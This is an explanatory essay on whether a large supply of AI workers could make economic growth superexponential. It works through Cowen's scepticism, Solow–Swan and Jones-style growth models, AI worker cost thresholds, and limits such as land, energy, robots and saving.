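# Would a large supply of AI workers make economic growth superexponential? The case for and against population-based growth models

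## The question and the growth theory it needs

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century. Clancy and Besiroglu both start from this record in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate about AI. Population-based growth models attribute such growth to people, because more people have more ideas and ideas make everyone more productive. Artificial intelligence might supply more ideas without more people. In this debate, an AI worker is the computing power, software and equipment that do the work of one average human worker. Some of these models imply that if firms could build AI workers as fast as they build computers, the growth rate would keep rising.

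Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the models rely too heavily on population. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him at a conference in 2024, a day after the Stanford economist Charles (Chad) Jones spoke there, and released the interview on 9 January 2025. Patel said that population was the main input to Jones's model, in which people produce the ideas, and that increasing the population tenfold in the model gives explosive growth. Cowen replied that it was "far too much a one-factor model" and that he did not find it very predictive.

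One of Cowen's reasons was that the world's effective population, measured by purchasing power, had grown a great deal, yet many fields had become less innovative, at least until about four years earlier. He thought the quality of the best people and institutions mattered more. He also argued from bottlenecks. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output more tightly, and extra intelligence is worth less and less. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes the candidates he later gave *The Economist* for the scarce inputs: energy, regulation, data, "human stupidity", or just sluggish institutions.

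Cowen's other main argument was cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending as those that improve quickly get cheaper. By his rough count, government, health care, education and nonprofits make up half of the US economy, and he thought it would take perhaps 30 years for better users of AI to replace them. Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers' wages rise because barbers could work elsewhere, and with AI every barbershop could have a thousand times the staff. Cowen answered that cost disease was only one case of the general problem with bottlenecks. That is true, but it leaves open which input would be scarce in the barbershop.

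Cowen estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. A few weeks later, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) listed his reasons and called that number "very much a guess". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported in May 2026 that Cowen still expected growth to rise from 2% to 2.5%.

Jones expects less than Patel's question suggested. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) argues that weak links will slow the effects of AI. Weak links are essential tasks that limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. If AI eventually automates nearly all of these tasks, he writes, growth could pass 5% a year. Jones has been on leave at the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but he finished the article before the company approached him. The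 two economists are closer on the forecast than on the model, but the model matters more for predicting what happens if AI workers become very plentiful.

### Output, inputs and productivity

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. If a town has 1,000 people who each produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, its GDP is $50 million. If another 1,000 people move in and each produce the same amount, GDP doubles to $100 million and GDP per person stays at $50,000. Growth rates in this debate are adjusted for inflation.

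A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual textbook version, the Cobb–Douglas function, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is labour. The exponent α is the percentage rise in output that comes from 1% more capital; a third is a common value. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: the output that an economy obtains from given quantities of labour and capital. If a bakery keeps the same ovens and the same bakers, and a better recipe gets 10% more bread out of them, its TFP has risen by 10%.

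With α at one third, doubling only the workforce raises output by 59%. Output per worker falls by 21%, because each worker now has half as much equipment. Doubling both workers and equipment doubles output. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and Besiroglu explains the replication argument for it in the debate with Clancy. A firm that wants twice the output can build a second copy of its factory and staff it the same way.

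The replication argument doesn't apply to ideas, because using an idea doesn't use it up. The second bakery needs its own ovens, but it can use the first one's recipe. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and if the larger economy also finds enough new ideas to double A, output quadruples. Production then has increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output.

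The central theoretical point in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* is that increasing returns can drive accelerating growth when they are returns to accumulable inputs. An input is accumulable if people can raise its stock by investing output. Machines are accumulable and land mostly isn't. Human workers fit this definition poorly, because a richer country can't buy more of them on demand and in recent times has tended to have fewer children. AI workers would make labour accumulable.

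Later sections rely on the distinction between a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output, and a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in output's growth rate. The difference shows up in two economies that would otherwise grow at 2% a year. If one gets a single 10% gain in output and the other gets Cowen's extra half point of growth every year, the first stays ahead for about 19 years, and the second leads from then on. Cowen told Patel that half a point makes an enormous difference over 30 or 40 years. "Enormous" seems a little too strong, but the gain is well worth having, as it makes the economy 16% larger after 30 years and 22% larger after 40.

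Both effects can operate at once. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a projection in which productivity growth of 1.5% a year yields 33% over 20 years, while a one-time gain from AI plus an extra percentage point of annual growth nearly doubles output. Growth of 2.5% a year would raise output by only about 64% over that period, so the rest comes from the one-time gain.

People are bad at judging growth rates, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about levels first. An economy that becomes twice as rich in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as rich grows 16.6% a year. At 30% a year, an economy would be about 51 times as rich after 15 years.

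### Growth that speeds up

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of a virus whose carriers double every week. The number of new cases keeps climbing, but the growth rate stays at 100% a week. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A simple equation covers both. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it as

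dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is output, t is time and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s × y^B. If B is zero, the rate is just s and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the rate rises with output. Kremer (1993) derived the case B = 1 for population, in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so twice the people means twice the rate.

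When B is positive, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and the proof is short. Consider the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as output grows. By the chain rule its rate of change is −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt, and putting in the equation for dy/dt reduces this to −B × s, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line and hits zero after y₀^(−B) / (B × s) years, where y₀ is output at the start. Zero for y^(−B) means infinity for y. The initial growth rate is s × y₀^B, so the waiting time is simply

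1 / (B × initial growth rate)

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. The International Monetary Fund expects world output to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so 3% is a fair starting rate. With B = 1, the model's output becomes infinite after 1/0.03, or about 33, years. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, which gives about 61 years.

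With B = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, then 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 33 years. The table shows output on each path as a multiple of its starting value, along with the growth rate at that moment.

| Years from start | Constant 3% (B = 0) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 times, 3% | 1.4 times, 3.6% | 1.4 times, 4.3% |
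| 20 | 1.8 times, 3% | 2.1 times, 4.5% | 2.5 times, 7.5% |
| 30 | 2.5 times, 3% | 3.5 times, 5.9% | 10 times, 30% |
| 50 | 4.5 times, 3% | 24 times, 17% | past the date of infinity |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first decade or so, especially given recessions and measurement error. A few years of ordinary or strong growth are therefore weak evidence about whether B is positive.

Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite, because something would run short first and the equation would stop holding. Roodman suggests reading the infinity as a sign that output may increase greatly, or that the system may break down if growth undermines an input it needs. Superexponential growth also doesn't always imply infinite output by a finite date. If the growth rate itself rises by 1% a year, from 3% to 3.03% and so on, output grows ever faster but is still finite on every date.

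The exponent b also has an economic meaning. If an economy has a single accumulable input, x, produces x^(1+b), and invests a fixed share s of its output in more x, then x grows at the rate s × x^b. Growth is steady only if b is exactly zero, which means constant returns. If b is positive, which means increasing returns, growth is hyperbolic. Roodman makes a similar point about standard growth models: once every input is accumulable, they almost never produce steady growth unless the modeller builds it in. He concludes that theory explains acceleration more easily than it explains the constant growth of the last two centuries.

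Cowen draws the opposite lesson from the same puzzle. US growth has stayed close to 2% through electrification, a depression and several wars. He says he can't model why, and that anyone else who can't should be wary of predictions far from 2%. This seems right as a warning about confidence, but it also applies, less strongly, to his own prediction of 2.5%, because a pattern that nobody understands could end for unknown reasons.

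"Explosive growth" is a separate idea that refers to how fast an economy grows. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* defines it as growth of more than 30% a year. Patel asked Cowen about "20% plus", and Besiroglu's definition is at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. If an economy's growth rate rose gradually from 2% to 5% over a century, its growth would be superexponential but too slow to count as explosive. If the rate instead jumped to 30% and stayed there, growth would be explosive but, after the jump, only exponential.

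### What the two sides are disagreeing about

Patel and Cowen were partly talking past each other, because "more workers means more growth" can mean several things.

A claim about superexponential growth can be about total output or output per person. With human workers, total output can easily rise without output per person rising, as in the town whose population doubled while its average income stayed the same. AI workers don't count as population. If the town had instead added 1,000 AI workers, with the machines and buildings to match, its GDP would still have reached $100 million, but that would average $100,000 for each of the original 1,000 people, regardless of who received the income. So a historical case in which population rose and incomes didn't is evidence against the claim that more people make everyone more productive, but much weaker evidence about how AI workers would affect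 income per human.

The effect on growth also depends on whether labour increases once or keeps increasing. Patel asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled tomorrow. Cowen expected energy use to double over time, and was not sure that the growth rate would change noticeably. Even in standard theory, this is a reasonable answer for the long run. With technology unchanged, a single doubling raises output by 59% at once and by 100% when equipment has caught up. Growth then returns to its old rate, so the doubling has only a level effect. But Cowen's answer doesn't address the case for superexponential growth, which concerns a labour force that never stops growing because each year's output pays for more AI workers.

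Patel then asked the reverse question, whether a world with a tenth of the people could have an economy of today's size. Cowen said no, and called the relationship "oddly asymmetric" because shrinking the population can destroy an economy, as shrinking destroys companies, while increasing it need not bring proportional gains. The production function above has no such asymmetry, since halving the workforce exactly undoes doubling it. Cowen may be right about sudden collapses, which destroy organisations and specialised skills. But the world once had a tenth of its present population, and if today's economy could not exist at that size, population growth since then must have contributed to economic growth.

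Extra workers can make more goods or produce more ideas. AI workers who staff warehouses add to L, while those who do research may add to A. Increasing returns arise because every firm can then use the new ideas. Cowen's objections concern both the production of ideas and their use. His remark about fields becoming less innovative is about production, and his example of clean water is about use. Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply, he said, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. A case from his later list involves both production and use. If AI multiplies the number of good drug ideas by ten, the pace of new medicines will depend on how fast the regulator approves them.

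Patel's best counterexample to Cowen's bottlenecks was China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of about $200 a head. His reply is partly right, because China could adopt methods that richer countries had already worked out, so its TFP could rise much faster than the world's stock of ideas. China's growth does show that factories, power stations and institutions can expand at 10% a year for a long time, which is evidence against some of the bottlenecks on Cowen's list. It doesn't show how fast an economy would grow if it already used the best methods available and had to find new ones itself.

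## What the Solow–Swan model says when labour can be copied

Extra workers can raise output even if nobody has a new idea. The standard tool for working out by how much is the Solow–Swan model, which Robert Solow in the United States and Trevor Swan in Australia published independently in 1956. An economy in this model saves a fixed share of its output and invests it in capital, while its workforce grows at a rate that the model takes as given. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, allowed for many production functions. Swan's published version used only the Cobb–Douglas function given earlier, as Dimand and Spencer (2008) explain in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*. Take its exponent on capital, α, to be 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for labour. Capital grows by what the economy invests and shrinks by what wears out:

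dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K

Here s is the saving rate and δ is depreciation, the share of the capital stock that wears out each year.

Capital alone can't keep this economy growing. Doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 23%, but it doubles the number that wear out. Eventually all investment goes to replacing old machines and equipping new workers. Output then grows only as fast as the workforce, plus whatever rising TFP adds. If TFP rises by 1% a year, output per worker eventually grows by 1.4% a year, because the extra output also allows more investment.

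### One doubling of the workforce

If the workforce doubles overnight and α is 0.3, output rises by 62% at once (2^0.7 is 1.62), and output per worker falls by 19%. Machines are now scarce relative to workers, so each new one adds more to output than before, and the capital stock starts to grow. With a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and no other source of growth, output is 83% above its starting level after 20 years. Output eventually doubles, and output per worker returns to its starting level. If the new workers are AI workers, GDP per human rises by 62% at once and eventually doubles.

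Wages do much worse. In a competitive market, workers earn what one more worker would add to output. If AI workers compete for every job, human wages fall by 19% and then slowly recover to their old level. Labour still receives 70% of income, but humans now supply only half of the labour, so their wages make up 35% of income. The entire long-run gain goes to the owners of the machines and the AI workers.

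The AI workers in this example arrive free and never wear out, which is a generous assumption. For the growth rate to stay higher, investors have to keep buying more of them.

### Investment that buys workers

In the 1956 model, saving adds machines but not workers. Solow wrote in a footnote that "capital cannot be used to produce labor". AI workers remove this restriction because capital can be used to produce them.

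Suppose investors can buy as many AI workers as they like at a cost of c each. Let W be the value of everything they own, which is K in machines plus c × L in AI workers, where L is the number of AI workers, and let both wear out at the rate δ. We can ignore human workers in the long run, because their number hardly changes while AI workers multiply.

For a given W, output is highest when investors hold a share α of it in machines and 1−α in AI workers. A dollar spent on either then adds the same amount to output. So K is αW and L is (1−α)W/c, and putting these into the production function gives

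Y = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(α−1) × W

Output is now proportional to wealth. Wealth grows by s × Y − δ × W a year, and dividing by W gives the growth rate:

g = s × A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) × c^(α−1) − δ

With α at 0.3, the two terms in α multiply to 0.54. Everything on the right is constant, so growth is exponential. It can be much faster than before, because machines and workers grow together and neither becomes scarce. Doubling the saving rate also doubles growth before depreciation, whereas in the original model a higher saving rate makes a country richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

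Solow's paper contains a closely related result for an economy where the real wage is fixed and employers can hire as many people as they want at that wage. Capital per worker then stays constant, and employment grows exponentially until there are no unemployed people left to hire. AI workers at a fixed price are like those unemployed people, except that the supply never runs out.

### What would make the growth rate keep rising

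Even when firms can copy workers, the Solow–Swan model does not imply superexponential growth if A and c are fixed, however high the growth rate is. One argument against Cowen's scepticism relies on the model implying such growth, so it needs an extra assumption, though reasonable ones are available.

Rising TFP would be enough to make growth superexponential. TFP growth of 1% a year produces steady growth with human labour, but with AI labour the growth rate before depreciation is proportional to TFP. The same 1% would therefore raise the growth rate itself, from 30% to 30.3% after a year and about 33% after ten.

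A falling price of AI workers has the same effect, which could be much larger. If c halves every two and a half years, the growth rate before depreciation rises by 62% with each halving, from 30% to 79% after five years. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, also find that in a broad class of models, if capital can replace labour and keeps getting more productive, the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite on every date.

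The best-known early estimate, from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), relies on falling computer prices. In its model, computers first help human workers and then, once cheap enough, replace them. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, general technology improves by 1% a year and population grows by 1.5% a year. Under these assumptions, world output grows by 4.3% a year before machines replace workers and by 45% a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If people still insist on human service for some jobs, so that human labour's exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero, output doubles every 27 months.

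Almost all of the 45% comes from falling computer prices. The steady growth rate after the transition is the sum of 1% from general technology and 0.27 times the 35% annual fall in computer prices, divided by 0.23. If prices stopped falling, growth would be only 4.3%, the same as before the transition.

Hanson's growth rate is steady because he chose assumptions that keep it so. The exponents on his inputs add up to 0.77, so doubling all of them raises output by only 71%. He rightly described this as conservative. In a simplified version of his model, Trammell and Korinek attribute the missing 0.23 to land and note that without land the growth rate would never become steady.

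Costs can also fall as manufacturers learn from making more. More output then makes AI workers cheaper, which raises output further. When Hanson added this kind of learning, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth kept accelerating and never settled at a steady rate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the learning rate of solar panels to robots, so their cost falls by about 20% each time total production doubles. If AI workers followed the same curve, investors with twice the wealth could buy more than twice as many, and the economy would have increasing returns. The growth rate would then rise with roughly the fourth root of output, so B in Roodman's equation would be about 0.25, and growth would be hyperbolic even without research. This couldn't last, because hardware will always need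 some materials and energy, but a 20% fall per doubling is ordinary for a manufactured product.

The claim about Solow–Swan is wrong as stated but easy to repair. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, so a model that holds its price constant omits an important trend.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers into the model with constant prices and constant TFP. They took the US economy of 2019, with output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Solving the production function for A gives about 2,337. Ignoring depreciation, growth then reaches 30% a year if

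c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The exponent 10/7 is one divided by labour's exponent of 0.7. At a saving rate of 20%, an AI worker must cost no more than about $15,000. The paper's summary of its inputs lists 165 million workers, while Appendix D lists 180 million. Using the lower number would raise the $150,000 to about $165,000, which is too small a difference to matter.

The estimated cost of an AI worker matters far more. Erdil and Besiroglu took Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and assumed that AI software could be as efficient as the brain. They also assumed that a dollar of hardware delivers 2 × 10^18 operations a year. This gives $15,000 per AI worker, which is right at the threshold.

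Their own hardware figures give a higher cost. The chip they used, Nvidia's H100, cost around $30,000 and could do about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation it does the work of 1.6 brains, so the chip alone costs $18,750 per worker. Adding the $30,000 they allowed for energy over three years brings the cost to $37,500 per worker, or $12,500 a year. The paper's $15,000 therefore looks like a rounded annual running cost, whereas the cost in the model should be the full price of acquiring a worker.

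The energy allowance, however, is very generous. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $30,000 would supply a constant 11 kilowatts for three years, which is a lot for one chip. The true 2023 figure was probably closer to $18,750 than to $37,500.

Depreciation is a bigger problem, because the formula assumes that it is far below 30% a year, but hardware that lasts three years loses about a third of its value annually. The table shows both cases at a saving rate of 20%. In the last column, AI workers lose a third of their value each year, other capital loses 5%, and investors split their money between the two in the proportion that gives the fastest growth.

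| Cost of one AI worker | Basis | Growth ignoring depreciation | Growth with depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Brain needs ten times more computing | 6% | none |
| $37,500 | 2023 chip plus full energy allowance | 16% | none |
| $18,750 | 2023 chip alone | 26% | 5% |
| $15,000 | Erdil and Besiroglu's figure | 30% | 9% |
| $7,600 | 2023 chip alone, at the projected price for late 2026 | 49% | 26% |

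"None" means that AI workers wear out faster than saving can replace them, so they can't sustain growth by themselves. Including depreciation lowers the threshold for 30% growth from $15,000 to about $6,700.

The last row uses the price trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, with the cost of computing halving every two and a half years. If that trend has held since they wrote, an AI worker whose chip cost $18,750 would cost about $7,600 at the end of 2026, and the $37,500 version about $15,000. At the lower price, the economy is again close to the threshold, and a few more years of falling prices would take it past that point.

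Erdil and Besiroglu also reply that doubling the saving rate to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached, would restore 30% growth even if everything lost 30% of its value a year. They expect software to become more efficient than the brain, and point out that firms could copy the best AI workers instead of hiring from a mixed pool. Either would lower c. But the estimate of the brain's computing could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and they accept that the higher figure makes explosive growth look unlikely at 2023 prices.

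The threshold shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't support a confident prediction, because fairly ordinary changes in the inputs shift the result from no lasting growth to growth of 26% a year.

### The changeover from human to AI labour

These growth rates all describe an economy in which AI workers already do nearly all the work. During the transition to that economy, growth can look superexponential even if it isn't in the long run.

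Suppose a country has 180 million human workers and 1.8 million AI workers, and the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year. At first the total workforce grows by only 0.3% a year. Its annual growth rate rises to 3.6% after ten years, 20% after 20 years and 29% after 30 years. The rate rises because AI workers become a larger share of the total, even though their own growth rate never changes, and the acceleration stops once they are nearly all of it. An economist who saw only the first 20 years might well fit a hyperbola to the rising growth rate.

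Growth would be faster at first if AI workers became available overnight at $15,000 each. The US figures above imply about $389,000 of capital per worker, so labour would be very scarce relative to capital, and investors would buy only AI workers. A year's saving of $4 trillion would pay for 267 million of them. Ignoring depreciation, output would more than double in the first year and rise about 18-fold in five and a half years. Growth would then slow to its steady rate of 30%.

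Nobody should expect this outcome, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million AI workers at most, so nobody could have bought 267 million at any price. Even in the steady state, each AI worker would pay for itself in about eight months, so buyers would bid up the price of chips until factories caught up. This would raise c just when the model's result depends on c staying low. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the effect of demand on price.

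In an appendix, they allow for slow construction by making new capital depend on a weighted average of past saving. If the average delay is three years, their formula reduces growth of 30% to about 19%. They call the effect minor, which is fair given how uncertain the other inputs are, but it takes growth well below their own definition of explosive.

Automation could still come quickly once it started. Hanson gives an example in which the human advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. With computer prices halving every two years and output per person growing by 22% a year, machines would take four years to go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters. The gap between easy and hard jobs may be far larger than a factor of three, in which case the changeover would take longer.

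### Land and energy

Solow assumed that land and similar resources were not scarce, and noted that scarce land would cause diminishing returns to capital and labour. Swan included land in his model. According to Dimand and Spencer, saving more in that model raises growth only temporarily, and technical progress keeps population pressure from ending growth in living standards. AI workers who multiply on a fixed amount of land face the same diminishing returns.

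How much this matters depends on the share of income that goes to the fixed inputs. Suppose their exponent is 0.1 and the exponents on everything else add up to 0.9. Ten times as many machines and AI workers then produce 7.9 times as much output, and a hundred times as many produce 63 times as much. If growth before depreciation starts at 30% a year, it falls to 24% after the tenfold increase and 19% after the hundredfold one. Without new ideas or falling prices, growth is slower than exponential and eventually stops.

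The essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this fragility a central criticism of Erdil and Besiroglu. If the exponent on inputs that people can accumulate is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually stop growth. If it is slightly above one, output accelerates towards infinity. This is correct, but output can rise a very long way before growth stops. With exponents adding up to 0.9 and depreciation of 5%, output grows about ten-million-fold. If depreciation averages 25%, because most of the capital is short-lived hardware, output grows only about fivefold. The hardware's depreciation rate therefore matters more here than whether returns are exactly constant.

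These calculations also use a Cobb–Douglas function, which keeps the fixed inputs' share of income at 10% however scarce they become. Real land may be harder to replace than this implies. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which land is at first plentiful and cheap. As machines and robots accumulate, land becomes the binding constraint, landowners end up with nearly all the income, and wages fall towards zero.

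Physical quantities give some idea of how soon that could happen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that buildings and towns cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the planet. If output needed land in strict proportion, an economy growing 30% a year would cover all the habitable land in 16 years. The practical limit would come sooner, because few people would want all that land built on, but even eight years of such growth would raise output eightfold.

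Energy supply has more room to grow in the long run, but power stations and grids take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts human energy use at about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and calculates that collecting the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply a hundred times current use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, emphasise how quickly growth uses up any such margin. They think AI could raise annual growth in electricity use from 3% to 15%. If all energy use grew at those rates, a hundredfold increase would take 156 years at 3% but only 33 years at 15%.

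Energy is therefore a strong objection to growth that accelerates forever, but a weak one to a few decades of very fast growth. It is less clear whether suppliers can build fast enough in the first years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's growth once reached around 15% in a year, and argue that AI workers who help with the building might double that. They estimate a 10% to 33% chance that land, energy or slow-growing capital would prevent explosive growth. The lower part of that range seems too low, since no large country has ever come near 30% annual growth.

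### Robots

The $15,000 covers the computing power an AI worker needs to think, but not the body it would also need to clean hotel rooms or lay bricks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot, from a 2015 report. If every AI worker needed a robot, c would be $115,000, and growth ignoring depreciation would be 7% instead of 30%. If a third of them needed one, growth would be 13%.

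The model seems to understate how much equipment AI workers need. When AI workers cost $15,000, the best split of investment gives each of them only about $6,400 of other capital, compared with $389,000 for an American worker in 2019. That might be plausible for a programmer, but not for a bus driver or a surgeon. The Cobb–Douglas function allows labour to replace equipment at any ratio, and here the model applies it at about one-sixtieth of the capital per worker in the US data.

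The usual reply is that robots will get much cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that with the learning rate of solar panels, 16.6 doublings of total production would cut the cost of a robot by 97.5%, say from $100,000 to $2,500. But 16.6 doublings means raising total production to about 100,000 times the number of robots made so far, so much of the saving would come after the expansion it is supposed to make possible.

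Growth also depends on how well robots can build more robots. Trammell and Korinek summarise a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray in which robots can replace people in ordinary production but are less good at making other robots. If robot factories still need human workers, the supply of those workers limits robot production, so robots raise the maximum level of output but produce no lasting growth. Growth continues only if a robot assigned to a well-equipped robot factory adds more than one robot to its output. Above that threshold, the economy grows at a steady rate that depends on saving, as in the formula for g. Treating the price c as constant assumes that the economy has passed this threshold.

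### Saving and consumption

The model's saving rate is fixed, although returns on investment would be far higher than anything people have experienced. Solow considered a version in which people save more when capital earns more, but noted that economists had debated whether they do without settling it. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AI might concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, which would raise the saving rate, but that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. If the saving rate fell from 20% to 10%, growth of 30% before depreciation would fall to 15%.

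Growth on this scale also requires people to want the extra output. When a human population doubles, twice as many people eat bread and rent flats, so the economy can grow by making more of the same things. AI workers aren't consumers in this model, so the existing humans would have to consume everything that isn't invested. At 30% growth, each person would consume about 14 times as much after ten years and 190 times as much after 20. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some merit, and expect explosive growth to be considerably harder to achieve if AI doesn't speed up research.

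They reply that rich people already consume far more than average without any new technology. Raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would increase GDP by orders of magnitude. The Foundation for American Innovation essay is sceptical, citing the comedian Jay Leno's car collection. Leno can own many cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them, so the collection is closer to saving than to consumption.

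The essay also warns that if owners spent their whole income on more capital, production would outpace consumption and profits would collapse. That doesn't apply at a saving rate of 20%, where people consume four fifths of output. The point about limited time is stronger. Most people could easily find uses for 14 times their present consumption, in larger homes, more travel, and far more care and teaching. It is much harder to imagine them wanting 190 times as much of today's goods and services, which are the only ones available without new ideas.

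## Models in which people, or AI workers, produce ideas

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Two bakeries, for example, can use the same recipe. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Paul Romer based a theory of growth on it in 1990.

Finding an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so ideas are worth more in a larger economy. In a town of 1,000 people with a GDP of $50 million, a discovery that makes everyone 1% more productive adds $500,000 a year. In a town twice the size, it adds $1 million. An extra oven adds about the same in either town. The larger town also has more people who might make the discovery, and their extra ideas produce increasing returns.

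Ideas also cross borders. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving quotes Charles Jones's remark that Belgium's growth doesn't come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. These models therefore don't predict that large countries grow faster than small ones. The relevant population is everyone who exchanges ideas, so comparing countries whose people trade and read each other's patents is a weak test of the models.

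### From Romer's model to Jones's

In Romer's model, researchers add to TFP according to

dA/dt = d × R × A

where R is the number of researchers and d is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of d × R. If 10,000 researchers raise TFP by 1% a year, 20,000 raise it by 2% a year, and they do so forever. A single increase in the number of researchers has a growth effect.

Jones objected in 1995 that this didn't fit the twentieth century. The United States and other rich countries had employed more and more researchers, and growth had stayed roughly where it was. He used a more general equation:

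dA/dt = d × R^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, as computers do for chemists, which raises φ, but they can also leave only harder discoveries to make, which lowers it.

Romer's model is the case where λ and φ are both exactly 1. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slowly dies out if φ is 0.99, and TFP reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is 1.01. Davidson sees no reason why the help and the hindrance should combine to make φ exactly 1, and it is hard to think of one.

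Jones assumed that φ is below 1. The long-run growth rate then follows in two steps. Dividing his equation by A gives

growth of TFP = d × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at 1−φ times the growth rate of TFP. So

long-run growth of TFP = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ / (1−φ)

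This r, the returns to research, is the percentage by which long-run TFP rises when research effort rises by 1%. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated φ at −2.1 from American data, assuming λ is 1, which makes r equal to 1/3.1, or 0.32. With that value, each time TFP doubles, keeping the same percentage growth rate takes 8.6 times as many researchers.

In these models, called semi-endogenous, research improves technology, but growth lasts only if research effort keeps growing, which eventually requires a growing population. With r at 0.32 and population growth of 1% a year, long-run TFP growth is 0.32% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) quotes a later calculation by Jones in which living standards eventually grow by 0.3% a year instead of 2%. Jones attributes only 0.3 points of the 2% growth over the previous 75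 years to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

Cowen objects that fields became less innovative while the world's effective population grew. This is a good objection to Romer's model but a poor one to Jones's, because Jones designed his model to produce that pattern. In Jones's own accounting, population also has a smaller direct role in recent growth than the label "one-factor model" suggests.

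A rival family of models keeps φ at 1 but spreads researchers more thinly as the economy grows. More people means more products, each with its own small research team, and growth depends on the size of that team. Pietro Peretto's 2020 version produces steady growth because new firms keep diluting research. Davidson put a little more weight on steady growth because of it, but objected that it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, when many industries are becoming more concentrated. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity, which is reason enough not to rely on it.

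### What a larger population does in Jones's model

Suppose research effort doubles once and then goes back to growing at its old rate. With r at 0.32, TFP ends up 25% higher than it would have been (2^0.32 is 1.25). If effort instead rises tenfold, TFP ends up roughly twice as high as it would have been. In both cases, TFP's growth rate returns to where it started, so a single increase in the number of people has only a level effect.

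The adjustment takes decades, though, and growth can be high in the meantime. The table assumes λ = 1 and starts with TFP growing at 1% a year because research effort grows at 3.1% a year. Research effort then jumps.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth, effort doubled | TFP above old path | TFP growth, effort up tenfold | TFP above old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 4% | 4.4% | 31% |
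| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 2.9% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 13% | 1.9% | 70% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 1.2% | 96% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 25% | 1.0% | 110% |

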